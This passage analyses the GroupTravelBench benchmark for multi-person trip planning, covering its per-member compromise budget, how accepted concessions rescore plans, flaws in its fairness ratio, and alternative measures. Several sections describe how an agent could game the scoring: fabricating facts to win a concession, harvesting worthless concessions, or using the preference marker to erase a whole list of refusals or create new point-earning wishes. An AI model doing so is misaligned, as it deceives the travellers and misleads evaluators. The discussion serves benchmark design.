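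A refusal uses up some of the agent's limited conversation time but carries no other penalty, because members don't become annoyed or less cooperative. An agent trying only to maximize its score should therefore ask a member to yield whenever a yes would improve the plan.

The flag also makes bargaining difficult. When a member yields, the machine-readable line replaces the value of one field and has no place for a condition. For example, Jun might say he'll visit the wall if the group takes the train. The software can record that he has dropped his refusal, but it can't record what he was promised in return or check that the agent kept the promise.

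Conflict modes leave more room for persuasion, because the model playing a party responds to the content of each proposal. A clever compromise might well succeed where a bare request would fail. But neither ProMediate nor SoCRATES tests the same request with and without a good reason, so it is hard to know how much the reason helps. Reasons may matter less in some modes than in others. Liu and colleagues found that competing parties often rejected even the best suggestions because their positions were entrenched.

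### What a rule that responds to reasons would need

A benchmark that tested persuasion would have to specify what changes each person's mind. *AcCoRD* does this in a limited way for a single user. Some of the user's preferences are impossible to satisfy, and each has a scripted fallback. In one shopping task, the user wants strawberry protein powder but is "willing to settle for vanilla if not possible". In a travel task, the user wants a business-class upgrade for under $150 but will go up to $200 if nothing cheaper exists.

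The user in AcCoRD gives way after learning a relevant fact, so simply asking them to yield should not be enough. The agent has to find out what the user wants, discover that it is unavailable and go back to the user to discuss an alternative. The travel tasks also include a decoy that meets every other preference but fails the fallback, which makes it hard to choose correctly by luck. Preferences that cannot be met were among the hardest for agents to handle, along with preferences that users form only after seeing new information.

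AcCoRD's script covers only one kind of reason for yielding, that the first choice does not exist. In a group, the first choice usually exists, but somebody else objects to it. The builders would need to write down why each member holds a preference and which facts or offers would change it. For example, Jun's table might record that he dislikes the City Wall because of the crowds, and that he would accept a visit before nine in the morning but would not be persuaded by hearing that Mei is very keen.

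ProMediate already has a condition of this sort in its hospital case, where the physician can agree to voluntary consultation "if some kind of political message has to be sent". A mediator that explains why the hospital must respond publicly to the lawsuits gives the physician a relevant reason. But the condition exists only in the prompt. Nothing outside the model checks whether the mediator has met it, and the physician can concede for other reasons.

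A stricter design would have software, or a second model with a narrow question to answer, decide whether the agent had met the condition. The model playing Jun would only put that decision into words. This should reduce the risk that an agreeable model yields to any polite message, but the second model might misjudge an argument that the builders had not foreseen.

The benchmark would also need to check that the agent's reasons are true. If Jun yields when he hears that the wall is quiet at eight, an agent could succeed by making that up. This problem does not arise with AcCoRD's impossible preferences, because the first choice really is unavailable. GroupTravelBench stores the results of the agent's searches, so its software could check some factual claims against them.

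Finally, the builders would have to show that the agent's reasons affect whether a member yields. They could send the same member a bare request, a request with an irrelevant reason, and a request with the reason listed in the member's table. If all three succeeded equally often, the benchmark would still measure only whether the agent asks.

### Checking that the settings work

A setting is useful only if the model playing the person follows it. Liu and colleagues asked students to rate how well each of 200 ProMediate conversations reflected its intended conflict mode. Three students rated each conversation, and the average was 3.87 out of 5. In a separate check on 60 conversations, 12 student volunteers gave an average of 3.61.

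A score of 4 means the mode is clear and well integrated, while a 5 means it is "too strong" and makes the conversation feel one-dimensional. The average of 3.87 is therefore close to what Liu and colleagues wanted. They don't report separate averages for the three modes, so a high average for the competing mode could mask a low one for the avoiding mode.

The ratings also concern style, and a party can sound accommodating without conceding anything. The runs without a mediator offer more direct evidence of yielding, since agreement rose most in accommodating groups and least in competing ones. This evidence is still imperfect, because the agreement score partly reflects a cooperative tone.

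Yun and colleagues used a stricter method for SoCRATES. They generated pairs of conversations with the same scenario, role and opponent, and changed only how emotionally reactive one party was supposed to be, using four levels from fully composed to fully reactive. Three crowdworkers compared each pair and chose the conversation in which the party seemed more reactive.

For DeepSeek-V3.2, the best of seven models, the majority choice matched the intended order in 87.2% of 160 pairs. The weakest model scored 70.4%, and guessing would give about 50%. The 87.2% figure may understate how well the setting works in the benchmark, which uses only the two extreme levels, and these should be easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones.

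However, this check tested how strongly parties react emotionally, not how readily they yield. A volatile party might give in quickly to end an argument, or might refuse to give in at all. For the conflict modes, Yun and colleagues rely on earlier studies, including ProMediate. Those earlier ratings came from conversations played by Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, under ProMediate's milder definitions, so they do not show that DeepSeek-V3.2 will put others' interests first when SoCRATES requires it.

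Cheng and colleagues report no comparable check for the flags in GroupTravelBench, although a flag would be the easiest setting to test. They could send the same requests to the same members with the flag on and with it off, then count how often the members agreed in each case. Repeating this for firm and mild preferences would also show how unwilling members respond when the agent asks them to give up something minor.

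## Limiting how often one person can be asked to yield

Cheng and colleagues limited each member in GroupTravelBench to two compromises so that an agent could not settle every conflict through the same willing person. After a member has agreed to two, the software changes their instructions so that they refuse further requests.

### From request to rewritten preferences

When Jun agreed to visit the City Wall in the Xi'an example, the model playing him added a machine-readable line, or marker, to his reply. Suppose he also refuses to visit the Bell Tower. The software then handles his agreement like this:

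1. The marker names one field of his table, in this case the attractions he refuses in Xi'an, and gives the complete new contents of that field. The new list contains only the Bell Tower.
2. If the field doesn't exist, or the agent had not just addressed Jun, the model has to write its reply again, up to three times.
3. Otherwise, the software copies the new list into Jun's effective preferences and lowers the number of compromises he has left by one.
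4. When that number reaches zero, the software rebuilds Jun's prompt with the instruction it gives to unwilling members.

Only accepted compromises, not refusals, count towards the limit, but the agent is instructed not to ask the same person about the same conflict more than twice.

Those instructions don't mention the budget. When Jun turns down a third request, the agent can't tell whether he has run out of compromises or cares more about this one. The order of requests therefore matters more than the agent has reason to expect. If it first asks Jun to put up with a luxury hotel and then with seafood, both of which he only mildly dislikes, it uses his whole budget to save two points, as many as the City Wall alone would have saved.

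### A willing member with six refusals

Suppose Jun is the only willing member of a group of five travelers, and he firmly refuses six places that the others want to visit. A plan loses two points for each refused place he has to visit, so a plan that takes him to all six loses 12 points. The software subtracts these points from the group's total before dividing it by the number of members.

With no limit on requests, the agent could make six requests and get six agreements. The 12 points of recorded harm would disappear without any penalty, although Jun would still spend his holiday visiting six places he had refused to see.

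With a budget of two, Jun gives up two refusals and keeps four. A plan that still takes him everywhere loses 8 points. If the agent instead sends Jun somewhere else during the four visits he still refuses, each two-way split loses one point. The total loss falls to 4 points, and Jun makes two unwelcome visits instead of six.

The budget protects Jun here only because the agent can split the group, which loses fewer points than overruling him. If the agent could not split the group, it might still take him to all six places, because the other four would gain more points from each visit than he would lose.

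### The price of splitting the group

In GroupTravelBench, the agent can split the group for attractions, meals, rest and travel within a city, but everyone must stay in the same hotel and travel between cities together. Cheng and colleagues chose these rules to match how groups usually travel. The agent can settle a disagreement about a temple or a restaurant by splitting the group, and it can let a tired grandparent rest while the others go out. If one person insists on flying between cities and another refuses, the agent has to persuade or overrule one of them.

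The penalty for a split is the number of parallel parties minus one. In one published example, six travellers form two parties in the morning and three in the afternoon, for a total penalty of 1 + 2 = 3 points. The itinerary must also include each party's travel between places. If Jun spends the morning at a museum, the agent has to schedule his journey to rejoin the others, so every split adds travel that the agent must schedule correctly.

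The following table shows how a single visit changes the group's total when Jun firmly refuses to go and is willing to yield:

| What the agent does | One other member insists on the visit | All four others insist on it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the place out | 0 | 0 |
| Takes everyone, against Jun's wishes | 0 | +6 |
| Sends Jun elsewhere | +1 | +7 |
| Persuades Jun, then takes everyone | +2 | +8 |

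A successful request is always worth one point more than a two-way split. If Jun refuses, the agent can still split the group, so asking first takes only some conversation time. The agent's instructions recommend the same order, presenting splitting as an option for strong conflicts that remain after attempts at compromise. But the scoring formula doesn't enforce this order, because the penalty is the same whether or not the agent asked anyone first.

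If Jun only mildly dislikes the place, a split saves one point and loses another, so the agent can do better than taking him along only by making a request.

The penalty also doesn't depend on who ends up with whom. It is one point whether six friends split into two groups of three or one of them goes off alone. In the group of five, Jun would spend four parts of the trip by himself, for a total penalty of 4 points. Many people would rather visit a dull temple with their friends than eat lunch alone, but the members' tables don't include a preference for company.

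### Weaknesses of a simple count

The budget counts all compromises equally. Giving up a mild dislike of seafood uses one compromise, and so does giving up a firm refusal worth twice as many points. If Lan raises her spending limit from 1,800 yuan, she uses one compromise whether the new limit is 1,900 or 5,000.

The marker creates a larger loophole because it replaces a whole field. The model playing a member is supposed to copy every item that the compromise doesn't affect. If Jun's six refusals were all attractions in Xi'an, they would be in one list. An agent could propose a plan that included all six, and a single "yes" could empty the list and erase all 12 points. This could also happen by accident if the model agreed to one visit and forgot to copy the other five refusals. The published checks cover the field and the preceding message, so they would not catch either case.

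Few members have long lists of refusals, which limits the damage. The benchmark's 2,748 members have 4,823 firm refusals, about 1.8 each, covering attractions, food and transport. But a budget of two therefore gives most members little protection, because an average willing member could give up every firm refusal without reaching the limit.

A marker can even make a concession raise the plan's score. In one published example, the agent asks a member to switch to high-speed rail, and the marker makes high-speed rail that member's new must-have. Someone who had insisted on flying would now appear to insist on the train, and the plan would earn two points for putting them on it. The agent's instructions for updating its own notes cover the reverse switch, from rail to a flight, and call only for deleting the old preference. An agent that followed them exactly could end up with notes that differ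 from the official record.

The budget also doesn't require the agent to spread compromises across the group. If three members are willing, the agent can take two compromises from one of them and none from the others. The scoring rules also influence whom it asks. Suppose Mei agrees to drop her wish to see the City Wall. The plan gains no points, because leaving out a wish never loses any. If Jun drops his refusal, the group can visit the wall and earn two points for Mei. To score highly, an agent should therefore ask the people who object to things, even when the people who want those things would find it easier to give way.

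### Gaps in the published rules

The description of GroupTravelBench is unclear about how many compromises some members start with. Generally, anyone can agree to at most two. But when the software marks a member as willing because their preferred transport doesn't run on the route, the description assigns that member a value of one, using the same symbol as for the number of compromises left. Read literally, this means the member can yield only once. The value could also be shorthand for "willing", since each task stores willingness as a yes or no.

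In the example, if Jun could yield only once, five refusals would remain, and the loss would be 10 points without splits or 5 with them.

It is also unclear what happens when an unwilling member gives way on a mild preference, which their instructions don't forbid. The software accepts markers from members with compromises left, which suggests that it would reject this one, but the listed reasons for rejecting a marker don't include having no compromises left. If the software ignored the change while the agreement stayed in the chat, the agent would record a compromise that never took effect.

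This gap affects willing members too, because they receive the same instruction after their second compromise. Their prompt also includes an instruction to hold firm once they reach the limit, regardless of how strong their preferences are. The model could follow either instruction, so the budget may be strict for firm preferences and looser for mild ones.

### How often the limit could matter

The agents that Cheng and colleagues tested rarely came near the limit. The table shows how many compromises each one obtained per task and how long it talked to the group:

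| Model | Compromises per task | Conversation rounds per task |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.65 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-30B (thinking) | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.30 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.26 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B (thinking) | 0.20 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B (instruct) | 0.15 | 4.2 |

Longer conversations did not reliably produce more compromises. GPT-5.1 had the longest conversations but obtained fewer compromises than most of the other models. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it tended to gather information rather than resolve conflicts. Qwen3-30B averaged only half a round per task but still obtained 0.31 compromises, so requests to yield must have made up much of its conversation.

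Averaged over four of the models, 67% of tasks had no accepted compromises and 2% had two or more. The budget can block a request only after one person has yielded twice. Some of the tasks in that 2% must have involved two different people yielding once each, so the budget probably affected fewer than 2% of tasks. Individual runs may have had more accepted compromises than these averages show.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that agents severely underuse compromise. They suggest this is because agents often plan around a conflict they can see instead of raising it, and often know too little about the members' wishes to notice a conflict.

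The 67% figure somewhat overstates the problem. Nearly 23% of tasks contain no counted conflict, so there was usually nothing to ask for. Even if none of those tasks produced a compromise, at least 57% of the tasks with a conflict didn't produce one either. Many conflicts are also too mild to need a concession. The figures include only accepted compromises, so they leave out every request that a member refused.

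About 54% of members are willing to yield, an average of 2.3 people per task. Each can compromise at most twice, so an agent could obtain about 4.6 compromises per task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro obtained only a seventh of that. A more thorough agent would reach the limit more often, since the average task has 7.5 conflicts.

Cheng and colleagues report no run in which they changed or removed the budget. For the models they tested, removing it would probably have made little difference to the scores. A more useful experiment would be to explicitly instruct an agent to press willing members as hard as it can, then compare its results under budgets of one, two and no limit. This would show whether the budget stops that strategy, as it was designed to.

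### Yielding to a stubborn party

*Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) examined what happens to a party that gives way easily in an automated negotiation, and tested several ways of protecting it. The experiment simulated two parties negotiating a contract with 100 optional clauses. The parties followed formulas rather than using language models. Every pair of clauses had a random value between −1 and +1 for each party, so the value of one clause depended on which others the contract included.

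A mediator started with a random contract and repeatedly proposed adding or removing one clause. If both parties accepted the change, the mediator continued from the new contract. Otherwise, it returned to the last contract both had accepted and proposed another change.

A stubborn party accepted a change only if it made the contract better for that party. A yielding party also accepted some changes that made it worse, with this probability:

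probability of accepting = e^(−loss / temperature)

The temperature is a number that starts high and falls as the negotiation goes on. The party accepts a loss of a tenth of the temperature about 90% of the time, and a loss equal to the temperature about 37% of the time. It therefore gives way often at first and hardly at all by the end. Yielding can help both sides, because accepting a slightly worse contract may lead to a much better one.

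The results depended on who was paired with whom. Each party's score is a share of the best contract it could have had for itself, while the joint score is a share of the best total that any single contract could give the two of them:

| Pairing | First party | Second party | Joint result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stubborn | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| First stubborn, second yielding | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
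| Both yielding | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Klein and colleagues call the drop to 0.51 the "conceder's penalty". It creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by being selfish but both end up worse off if they both are. A party facing a stubborn opponent earned about 0.73 by being stubborn and 0.51 by yielding. If the opponent yielded, it earned 0.99 by being stubborn and 0.84 by yielding, but two stubborn parties did worse than two yielding ones.

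The joint score does not show this penalty. It was 0.86 both when the two parties did about equally well and when one of them took nearly everything. A benchmark that reports only a group average would not show the penalty either.

Klein and colleagues first tried to make the yielding party less vulnerable by starting it at a low temperature, so that it gave way less often. The penalty disappeared, but the joint result was only slightly better than with two stubborn parties. They then let the yielding party turn stubborn once it recognised a stubborn opponent, which reduced the penalty but did not remove it. Recognising a stubborn opponent took several hundred proposals, and the first 100 had already fixed between 40% and 60% of the final joint value.

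The budget in GroupTravelBench resembles this second remedy, because a willing member turns stubborn partway through the conversation. It is cruder, since the change depends only on how many compromises the member has made. Jun would make two compromises and then stop, regardless of how much the others had given up.

### Keeping concessions in balance

Klein and colleagues eventually moved the risk from the parties to the mediator. Both parties could stay stubborn, but the mediator sometimes continued from a contract that one or both of them had rejected. The parties also marked each vote as strong or weak, and a strong "yes" from one could override a weak "no" from the other. When both voted honestly, each scored 0.84 and the joint result reached 0.99.

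This arrangement rewarded exaggeration. A party that marked all its votes as strong scored 0.93, while its honest opponent scored 0.66. Limiting the number of strong votes did not fix this. A low limit deprived the mediator of useful information, and a higher one let the exaggerating party save its strong votes until the end and use them to pass a series of changes in its own favour.

Requiring equal totals by the end of the negotiation wasn't enough either. The solution was for the mediator to count how often each party had got its way over the other's objection, and never let either get more than three ahead. An exaggerating party then scored 0.78 against an honest opponent's 0.81, and two honest parties still scored 0.84 each. Since neither could prevail much more often than the other, it made sense for each to save its victories for the changes it cared about most.

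*Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) achieved a similar balance without a mediator. Each party began with two tokens and had to give one to the other side to override an objection, so a party with no tokens couldn't override anything. The joint result was again about 99% of the best possible, and the parties needed about 200 exchanges, compared with 2,500 proposals in the mediated version.

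Under the token rule, a party that yields gains the means to get its way later. In GroupTravelBench, Jun's two compromises give him no such advantage, and he only responds more firmly when the agent asks for a third.

These results don't transfer directly to group travel because the experiments had two parties, whose choices depended on numbers instead of conversation. The running balance was also designed to discourage exaggeration, which GroupTravelBench already forbids. A benchmark that allowed members to overstate their wishes would need similar protection.

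### Other ways to set a budget

GroupTravelBench could use several other limits without changing the rest of its design. The table applies four of them to Jun's six firm refusals, still assuming that nobody else is willing to yield and that the plan includes all six visits. The amounts are illustrative.

| Limit | Compromises Jun makes | Points lost without splits | Points lost with splits |
|---|---|---|---|
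| None | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Two compromises per member (current rule) | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Four points' worth of preferences per member | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Four compromises for the whole group | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Rising price: first compromise free, second costs 1 point, third costs 2 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| No member more than two compromises ahead of any other | 2 | 8 | 4 |

A budget weighted by importance would give the same result as the current rule when every refusal is firm and the agent asks about them one at a time. It would differ when Jun gave up minor things, because he could drop four mild dislikes before reaching the limit. It would also close the loophole in the marker, because emptying a list of six firm refusals would use 12 points and the software would reject it. This is the easiest improvement to make, because the tables already record the strength of every preference. The builders' main difficulty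 would be deciding how many points each extra 100 yuan is worth.

A group-wide budget limits how much the agent can gain by persuasion, but it allows one person to be asked for every compromise. In the example, it is worse for Jun than the current rule. It would be more useful alongside an individual limit, where it would stop an agent from getting two compromises from every willing member of a large group.

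If the penalty rises with each compromise by the same member, the agent can keep asking but has to decide whether each request is worth it. Jun's second compromise saves two points but carries a one-point penalty, so it is exactly as good as a split. A third saves two points but carries a two-point penalty, so the agent has no reason to ask for it. If another member could resolve the conflict instead, their first compromise would carry no penalty, and the agent would have a reason to spread its requests. The benchmark's builders would have to tell the agent about the penalties, and their choice of penalties would affect the scores.

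A running balance addresses fairness most directly, but it depends heavily on what the software counts as a compromise. When only Jun is willing to yield, it works like a fixed cap, because the others never make the compromises that would allow the agent to ask Jun for more. When several people are willing, an agent could cheat by collecting worthless concessions. It might ask Mei to drop a wish that the plan was never going to meet, then use that to justify asking Jun for another compromise.

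Klein and colleagues avoided this problem by counting the objections that a party had lost, so a concession that involved no sacrifice could not restore the balance. A travel benchmark could similarly count how often the final plan goes against what each person originally wanted.

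## Scoring the plan after people have yielded

GroupTravelBench scores a plan against the members' effective preferences, so every accepted compromise changes the standard for the finished itinerary. Cheng and colleagues calculate four outcome scores by rule, and a compromise can change three of them even if the itinerary stays the same.

### Four scores and a worked example

Preference completeness is the share of the effective preferences that the agent's final notes get right:

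preference completeness = 100 × entries the agent recorded correctly / entries in the members' tables

A list earns credit for each matching item, while a budget or daily limit must match exactly. In the Xi'an example, the three friends have five entries: Mei's wish to see the City Wall, Jun's refusal to go there, his mild wish to take the train, Lan's budget, and her mild wish for dumplings. An agent that missed only the dumplings would score 80. Once Jun drops his refusal, the agent has three of the four remaining entries, so its score falls to 75 even though it still misses only the dumplings.

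The formula subtracts nothing for wrong notes. If the agent missed that Jun had yielded and kept his refusal on file, it would still score 75. The score can reveal a missed budget change, because the old amount no longer matches, but not a leftover refusal. A second measure, the share of the agent's notes that are correct, would reveal both.

Group utility measures how well the plan serves the members on average:

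group utility = (sum of the members' scores − penalties for splitting the group) / number of members

The strength of each entry sets the points:

| Entry | Plan follows it | Plan goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Must | +2 | 0 |
| Prefer | +1 | 0 |
| Avoid | 0 | −1 |
| Reject | 0 | −2 |
| Budget or daily limit | 0 | −2 |

The last row follows the published list of fields, but the agent's instructions put budgets and daily limits under a heading that awards two points for a satisfied preference. Taken literally, the instructions would give a member up to six extra points for a plan that stays within all three limits. The calculations below assume that members do not receive these extra points.

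Group fairness compares the worst-served member with the best-served one:

group fairness = 100 × lowest member's score / highest member's score

Plan validity is 1 if the itinerary passes all nine checks and 0 otherwise. The checks cover travel between cities, a hotel for every night, the order of times, overlapping activities, opening hours, local transport, the sequence of events within each day, costs and the list of participants.

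Suppose the three friends take the train to Xi'an, eat dumplings and spend 1,750 yuan each. The agent can handle the City Wall in three ways:

| City Wall | Mei | Jun | Lan | Split penalty | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun goes against his wishes | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | −50 |
| Jun spends the morning elsewhere | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50 |
| Jun agrees to go | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.33 | 50 |

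Fairness is the same in the last two rows because the software subtracts the split penalty from the group's total, not from anyone's own score. Fairness is also the same whether Jun avoids the wall or gives in and visits it.

A plan's validity does not affect its other scores. An itinerary that puts Mei in two places at once can earn points for both places. No tested model passed all nine checks on more than 12% of its plans, so most of the published utility figures are for trips that a group could not follow exactly as written.

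### How a compromise moves the yardstick

Choosing transport for another group shows the problem more clearly. Bo insists on flying, Tao insists on taking the train, and Hui refuses to fly. The table gives their scores before any division by group size:

| Trip and compromise | Bo | Tao | Hui | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, nobody yields | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Train, Bo's wish to fly deleted | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
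| Train, Bo's wish replaced with "must take the train" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Flight, nobody yields | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Flight, Hui's refusal deleted | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The group takes the same train in the first three rows. An unmet wish carries no penalty, so deleting Bo's leaves the total unchanged. If the machine-readable marker replaces the wish instead, the total doubles, and the software records that Bo wanted the train and got it. The published instructions allow either change.

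An agent that had already decided on the train could therefore gain two points by asking Bo to accept it. The request would be polite, and a real organiser might well make it, but it would not improve the trip.

Hui's case is different because no replacement is needed. Deleting her refusal removes a two-point loss, even though she still takes a flight that is just as long.

This makes agents harder to compare. Two agents on the same task may end up with different effective preferences, so the one with the higher utility may have written a better plan or obtained more compromises. The effect is probably small in the published results. If every compromise saved two points, the 0.65 compromises per task that DeepSeek-V4-Pro obtained would add roughly 0.3 to its group utility of 10.47. An agent that used the full compromise budget of every willing member could add about 2.2, more than the gap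 between many of the tested models.

### Whether consent should cancel a loss

A benchmark for mediation should not give the same score to an agent that takes Jun to the City Wall after he agrees and one that takes him there against his wishes. Scoring only against the original preferences would ignore his consent and score both agents the same, so agents would have no reason to ask anyone to yield.

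Agreement can also show what a person prefers. People sometimes state an objection more strongly than they feel it, or drop it when they learn how much a visit means to a friend. Scoring the plan only against Jun's first statement would not allow for him changing his mind.

But people can agree to something without liking it. Jun may accept the visit for Mei's sake and still have a dull morning, yet GroupTravelBench gives him the same score as someone who never objected. The flight-booking task by Lin and colleagues still counted that kind of sacrifice.

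The simulated members' consent is also weak evidence that they have changed their minds, since it depends mainly on a flag in their instructions.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes a general version of this dilemma. Methods that treat preferences as fixed can reward an AI system for influencing people in ways they may not want. The paper compares eight ways of defining good behaviour when preferences can change, and finds that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. In GroupTravelBench, scoring only on effective preferences rewards an agent for changing what people are on record as wanting, while scoring only on original preferences gives no credit for legitimate persuasion.

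The choice also affects fairness. In the Xi'an example, Jun is the worst-served member when he visits the wall against his wishes, and fairness is −50. When he agrees to the visit, fairness rises to 50. An agent can therefore make a plan look fairer by getting the worst-served member to give up more.

### Problems with the fairness ratio

*A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) lists the ratio of lowest to highest score among the measures already in use for group recommendation, the field that designs software to suggest films, restaurants or trips to several people at once. The ratio is simple, and 100 means that everyone did equally well. It becomes much harder to interpret away from that ideal:

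| Members' scores | Group fairness |
|---|---|
| 12, 10, 3 | 25 |
| 10, 10, 3 | 30 |
| 10, 3, 3 | 30 |
| 18, 16, 9 | 50 |
| −2, −4 | 200 |

Between the first and second rows, the best-served member loses two points and nobody gains, but fairness rises. In the third row, another member loses seven points and fairness stays at 30, because the ratio uses only the lowest and highest scores.

The fourth row adds six points to every score in the first, as would happen if members earned two points for each limit the plan respected. The differences between the scores stay the same, but fairness doubles. Fairness therefore depends on where the scale starts, and GroupTravelBench's scale has no natural starting point, since its builders could have deducted points for unmet wishes instead of awarding them for met ones.

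In the last row, the plan serves both members badly but scores 2, twice the supposed maximum, because the lowest score (−4) is divided by the highest (−2). If the highest score were zero, the ratio would be undefined. The published formula has no rule for either case.

Groups also score higher on this ratio when their members have similar numbers of wishes. If one person has only three firm wishes and a friend has six, a plan that meets them all earns six points for the first and 12 for the second, so fairness is only 50. *Credit Fairness* (2026), a study of shared computing resources, notes a similar weakness in this type of ratio, because participants with consistently low demands score badly under any allocation. The paper also uses a version that first divides each participant's result by what they would have had without sharing.

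These problems affect how researchers interpret training results. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, trained a Qwen model using four different reward signals, which are the scores that determine which behaviour training reinforces. They then tested the results on GroupTravelBench's 650 tasks:

| Reward used in training | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
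| None (starting model) | 6.17 | 48.1 |
| One overall rating | 6.50 | 46.4 |
| Ratings on fixed criteria | 6.31 | 46.6 |
| Yes/no checklist | 6.28 | 46.2 |
| Separate ratings for each traveller, with fixed weights | 7.07 | 49.8 |

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the three middle rewards may have encouraged the model to raise utility at the expense of equity. That is possible, but fairness would also fall if the model served the best-off travellers better and everyone else the same as before. For example, changing the scores from 10, 10 and 3 to 12, 10 and 3 raises utility and lowers fairness without making anyone worse off. The average score of the worst-off member would show which happened.

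### Why larger groups look less fair

Cheng and colleagues found that group fairness fell from about 75 in groups of two to about 35 in groups of six. They conclude that coordination becomes disproportionately harder as groups grow. But part of the fall would occur even if the agent served each person just as well in larger groups, because a larger group is more likely to include both someone with a very low score and someone with a very high one.

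Suppose each member's score is a random number between 5 and 15, with every value equally likely. For a group of *n* people:

expected lowest score = 5 + 10 / (*n* + 1)

expected highest score = 15 − 10 / (*n* + 1)

| Group size | Expected lowest | Expected highest | Lowest as a share of highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 71% |
| 3 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 60% |
| 4 | 7.0 | 13.0 | 54% |
| 5 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 50% |
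| 6 | 6.4 | 13.6 | 47% |

The average member scores 10 in every row. GroupTravelBench uses a slightly different method, calculating a ratio for each task and then averaging the ratios, but that method gives nearly the same fall here, from 73 to 48.

The size of the effect depends on the range of scores. If scores range from 6 to 15, the ratio is 75% for two people, which matches the reported starting point, and falls to 53% for six. On that assumption, this arithmetic effect accounts for about 22 of the 40 points that fairness lost in the experiment.

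The remaining 18 points may well reflect harder coordination, but larger groups also tend to take longer trips through more cities, which may contribute. Real scores are unlikely to follow such a neat random pattern, and members of the same group share some tastes.

A simple correction would be to calculate the ratio for every pair of members and average the results. In the random example, this average stays at about 73 for any group size, so a fall in it would be better evidence that larger groups were receiving less balanced plans. The correction would not fix the problems with negative scores or levelling down.

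### Scoring the same plan against both tables

Because yielding changes the preferences used to score a plan, the most direct remedy is to publish two group utilities, one based on members' original preferences and one based on their effective preferences. The software already keeps both preference tables, so researchers could rescore stored runs without new conversations.

When Jun agrees to visit the City Wall, the plan has an effective total of 4 and an original total of 2. The difference comes entirely from his compromise. A new agent that raised both totals would have written plans that suited people better from the start, while one that raised only the effective total would have gained by persuading people to yield.

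Researchers who want a single number could give consent partial credit:

member's score = original score + *c* × (effective score − original score)

Here *c* is a number from 0 to 1. GroupTravelBench in effect sets it to 1, so an accepted compromise removes the whole loss. Setting it to 0 would ignore consent. At 0.5, Jun's visit would lose one point, rather than two (at 0) or none (at 1), and his score would be 0. The plan would then total 3, the same as a plan that sends him elsewhere for the morning.

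No experiment has established the right value of *c*, and it probably varies. Someone who finds a quiet hour at the wall acceptable may lose almost nothing, while someone who gives in to end an argument may lose nearly as much as if nobody had asked. Publishing results for several values would show whether the ranking of agents depends on *c*.

The same rescoring would only partly fix the problem of Bo's sudden wish for trains, because any *c* above 0 would still count his concession as a gain. The software should also stop a compromise from creating a new wish that earns points.

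### Measuring who gave way

Two totals still do not show whether one person made all the sacrifices. For that, the benchmark needs each member's share of the concessions:

member's share = points that member gave up / points all members gave up

The points should come from the original table and count only where the final plan goes against an entry the member dropped. Suppose Jun gives up two firm refusals, Mei gives up one must-see place and Lan accepts a hotel she mildly dislikes. If the plan goes against all four entries, Jun has 4 points, Mei 2 and Lan 1, so Jun bears 57% of the burden, Mei 29% and Lan 14%.

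Subtracting the effective utilities from the original ones would miss Mei's concession, because an unmet wish never loses points. Counting the entries directly avoids this. A benchmark should also report the total points given up, since one person bearing the whole burden is not a serious problem if the burden is a single plate of seafood.

These shares cover only compromises that somebody agreed to. An agent could quietly leave out all of Lan's favourite places and never ask her to give them up. Zheng and colleagues describe a broader measure, based on the plan that would suit each person if they travelled alone:

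sacrifice = value of the best solo plan − value of the group's plan

A plan's average score can hide a large loss for one person. In one example, three travellers' satisfaction with a shared plan is 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80 out of 1. The average is 0.72, but the first traveller is 50% less satisfied than they would be travelling alone, while the others are only 3% and 11% less satisfied. Giving more weight to people whose needs are harder to meet assigns the first traveller 67% of the weight and lowers the plan's overall score to 0.55.

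Zheng and colleagues did not calculate solo plans in their experiments because of the work required. Instead, they estimated each person's weight from the number and strictness of their requirements and from their conflicts with others. The work is easier to justify for a fixed benchmark, because the builders would need only one good solo plan for each of the 2,748 members and could reuse it for every agent they tested. Solo plans would also put people with few wishes on a more equal footing with people who have many.

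### Scores that protect the worst-off member

Group recommendation researchers often judge a choice by its value to the least satisfied member, a rule known as least misery:

worst-off score = lowest member's score

Using the minimum score avoids several problems with the ratio. Taking points from the best-served member cannot improve the result, and negative scores keep their ordinary meaning. But the minimum depends on one person, so a plan could make five others much happier without changing it. The expected minimum also falls as the group grows, from 8.3 for two people to 6.4 for six in the random example, although less sharply than the ratio.

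*User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (2024) includes a measure that adds up the scores of the *k* worst-off people, which is less extreme than using only the lowest score. With *k* set to 2, a group of six would be scored on its two worst-off members.

Nash welfare multiplies the members' scores. Taking the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of members, makes groups of different sizes easier to compare:

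Nash score = (score 1 × score 2 × … × score *n*)^(1/*n*)

Any improvement for one person raises the product of the members' scores, but an extra point raises it more when it goes to somebody with a low score. The product rises by a third if a member goes from 3 to 4, but by only a twelfth if another goes from 12 to 13.

The table compares these measures on three possible plans for the same group. It also includes Jain's index, a common measure of equality from computer networking. The index is the square of the total score, divided by the product of the number of people and the sum of their squared scores.

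| Measure | Plan A: 12, 10, 3 | Plan B: 10, 10, 3 | Plan C: 9, 8, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 8.33 | 7.67 | 8.00 |
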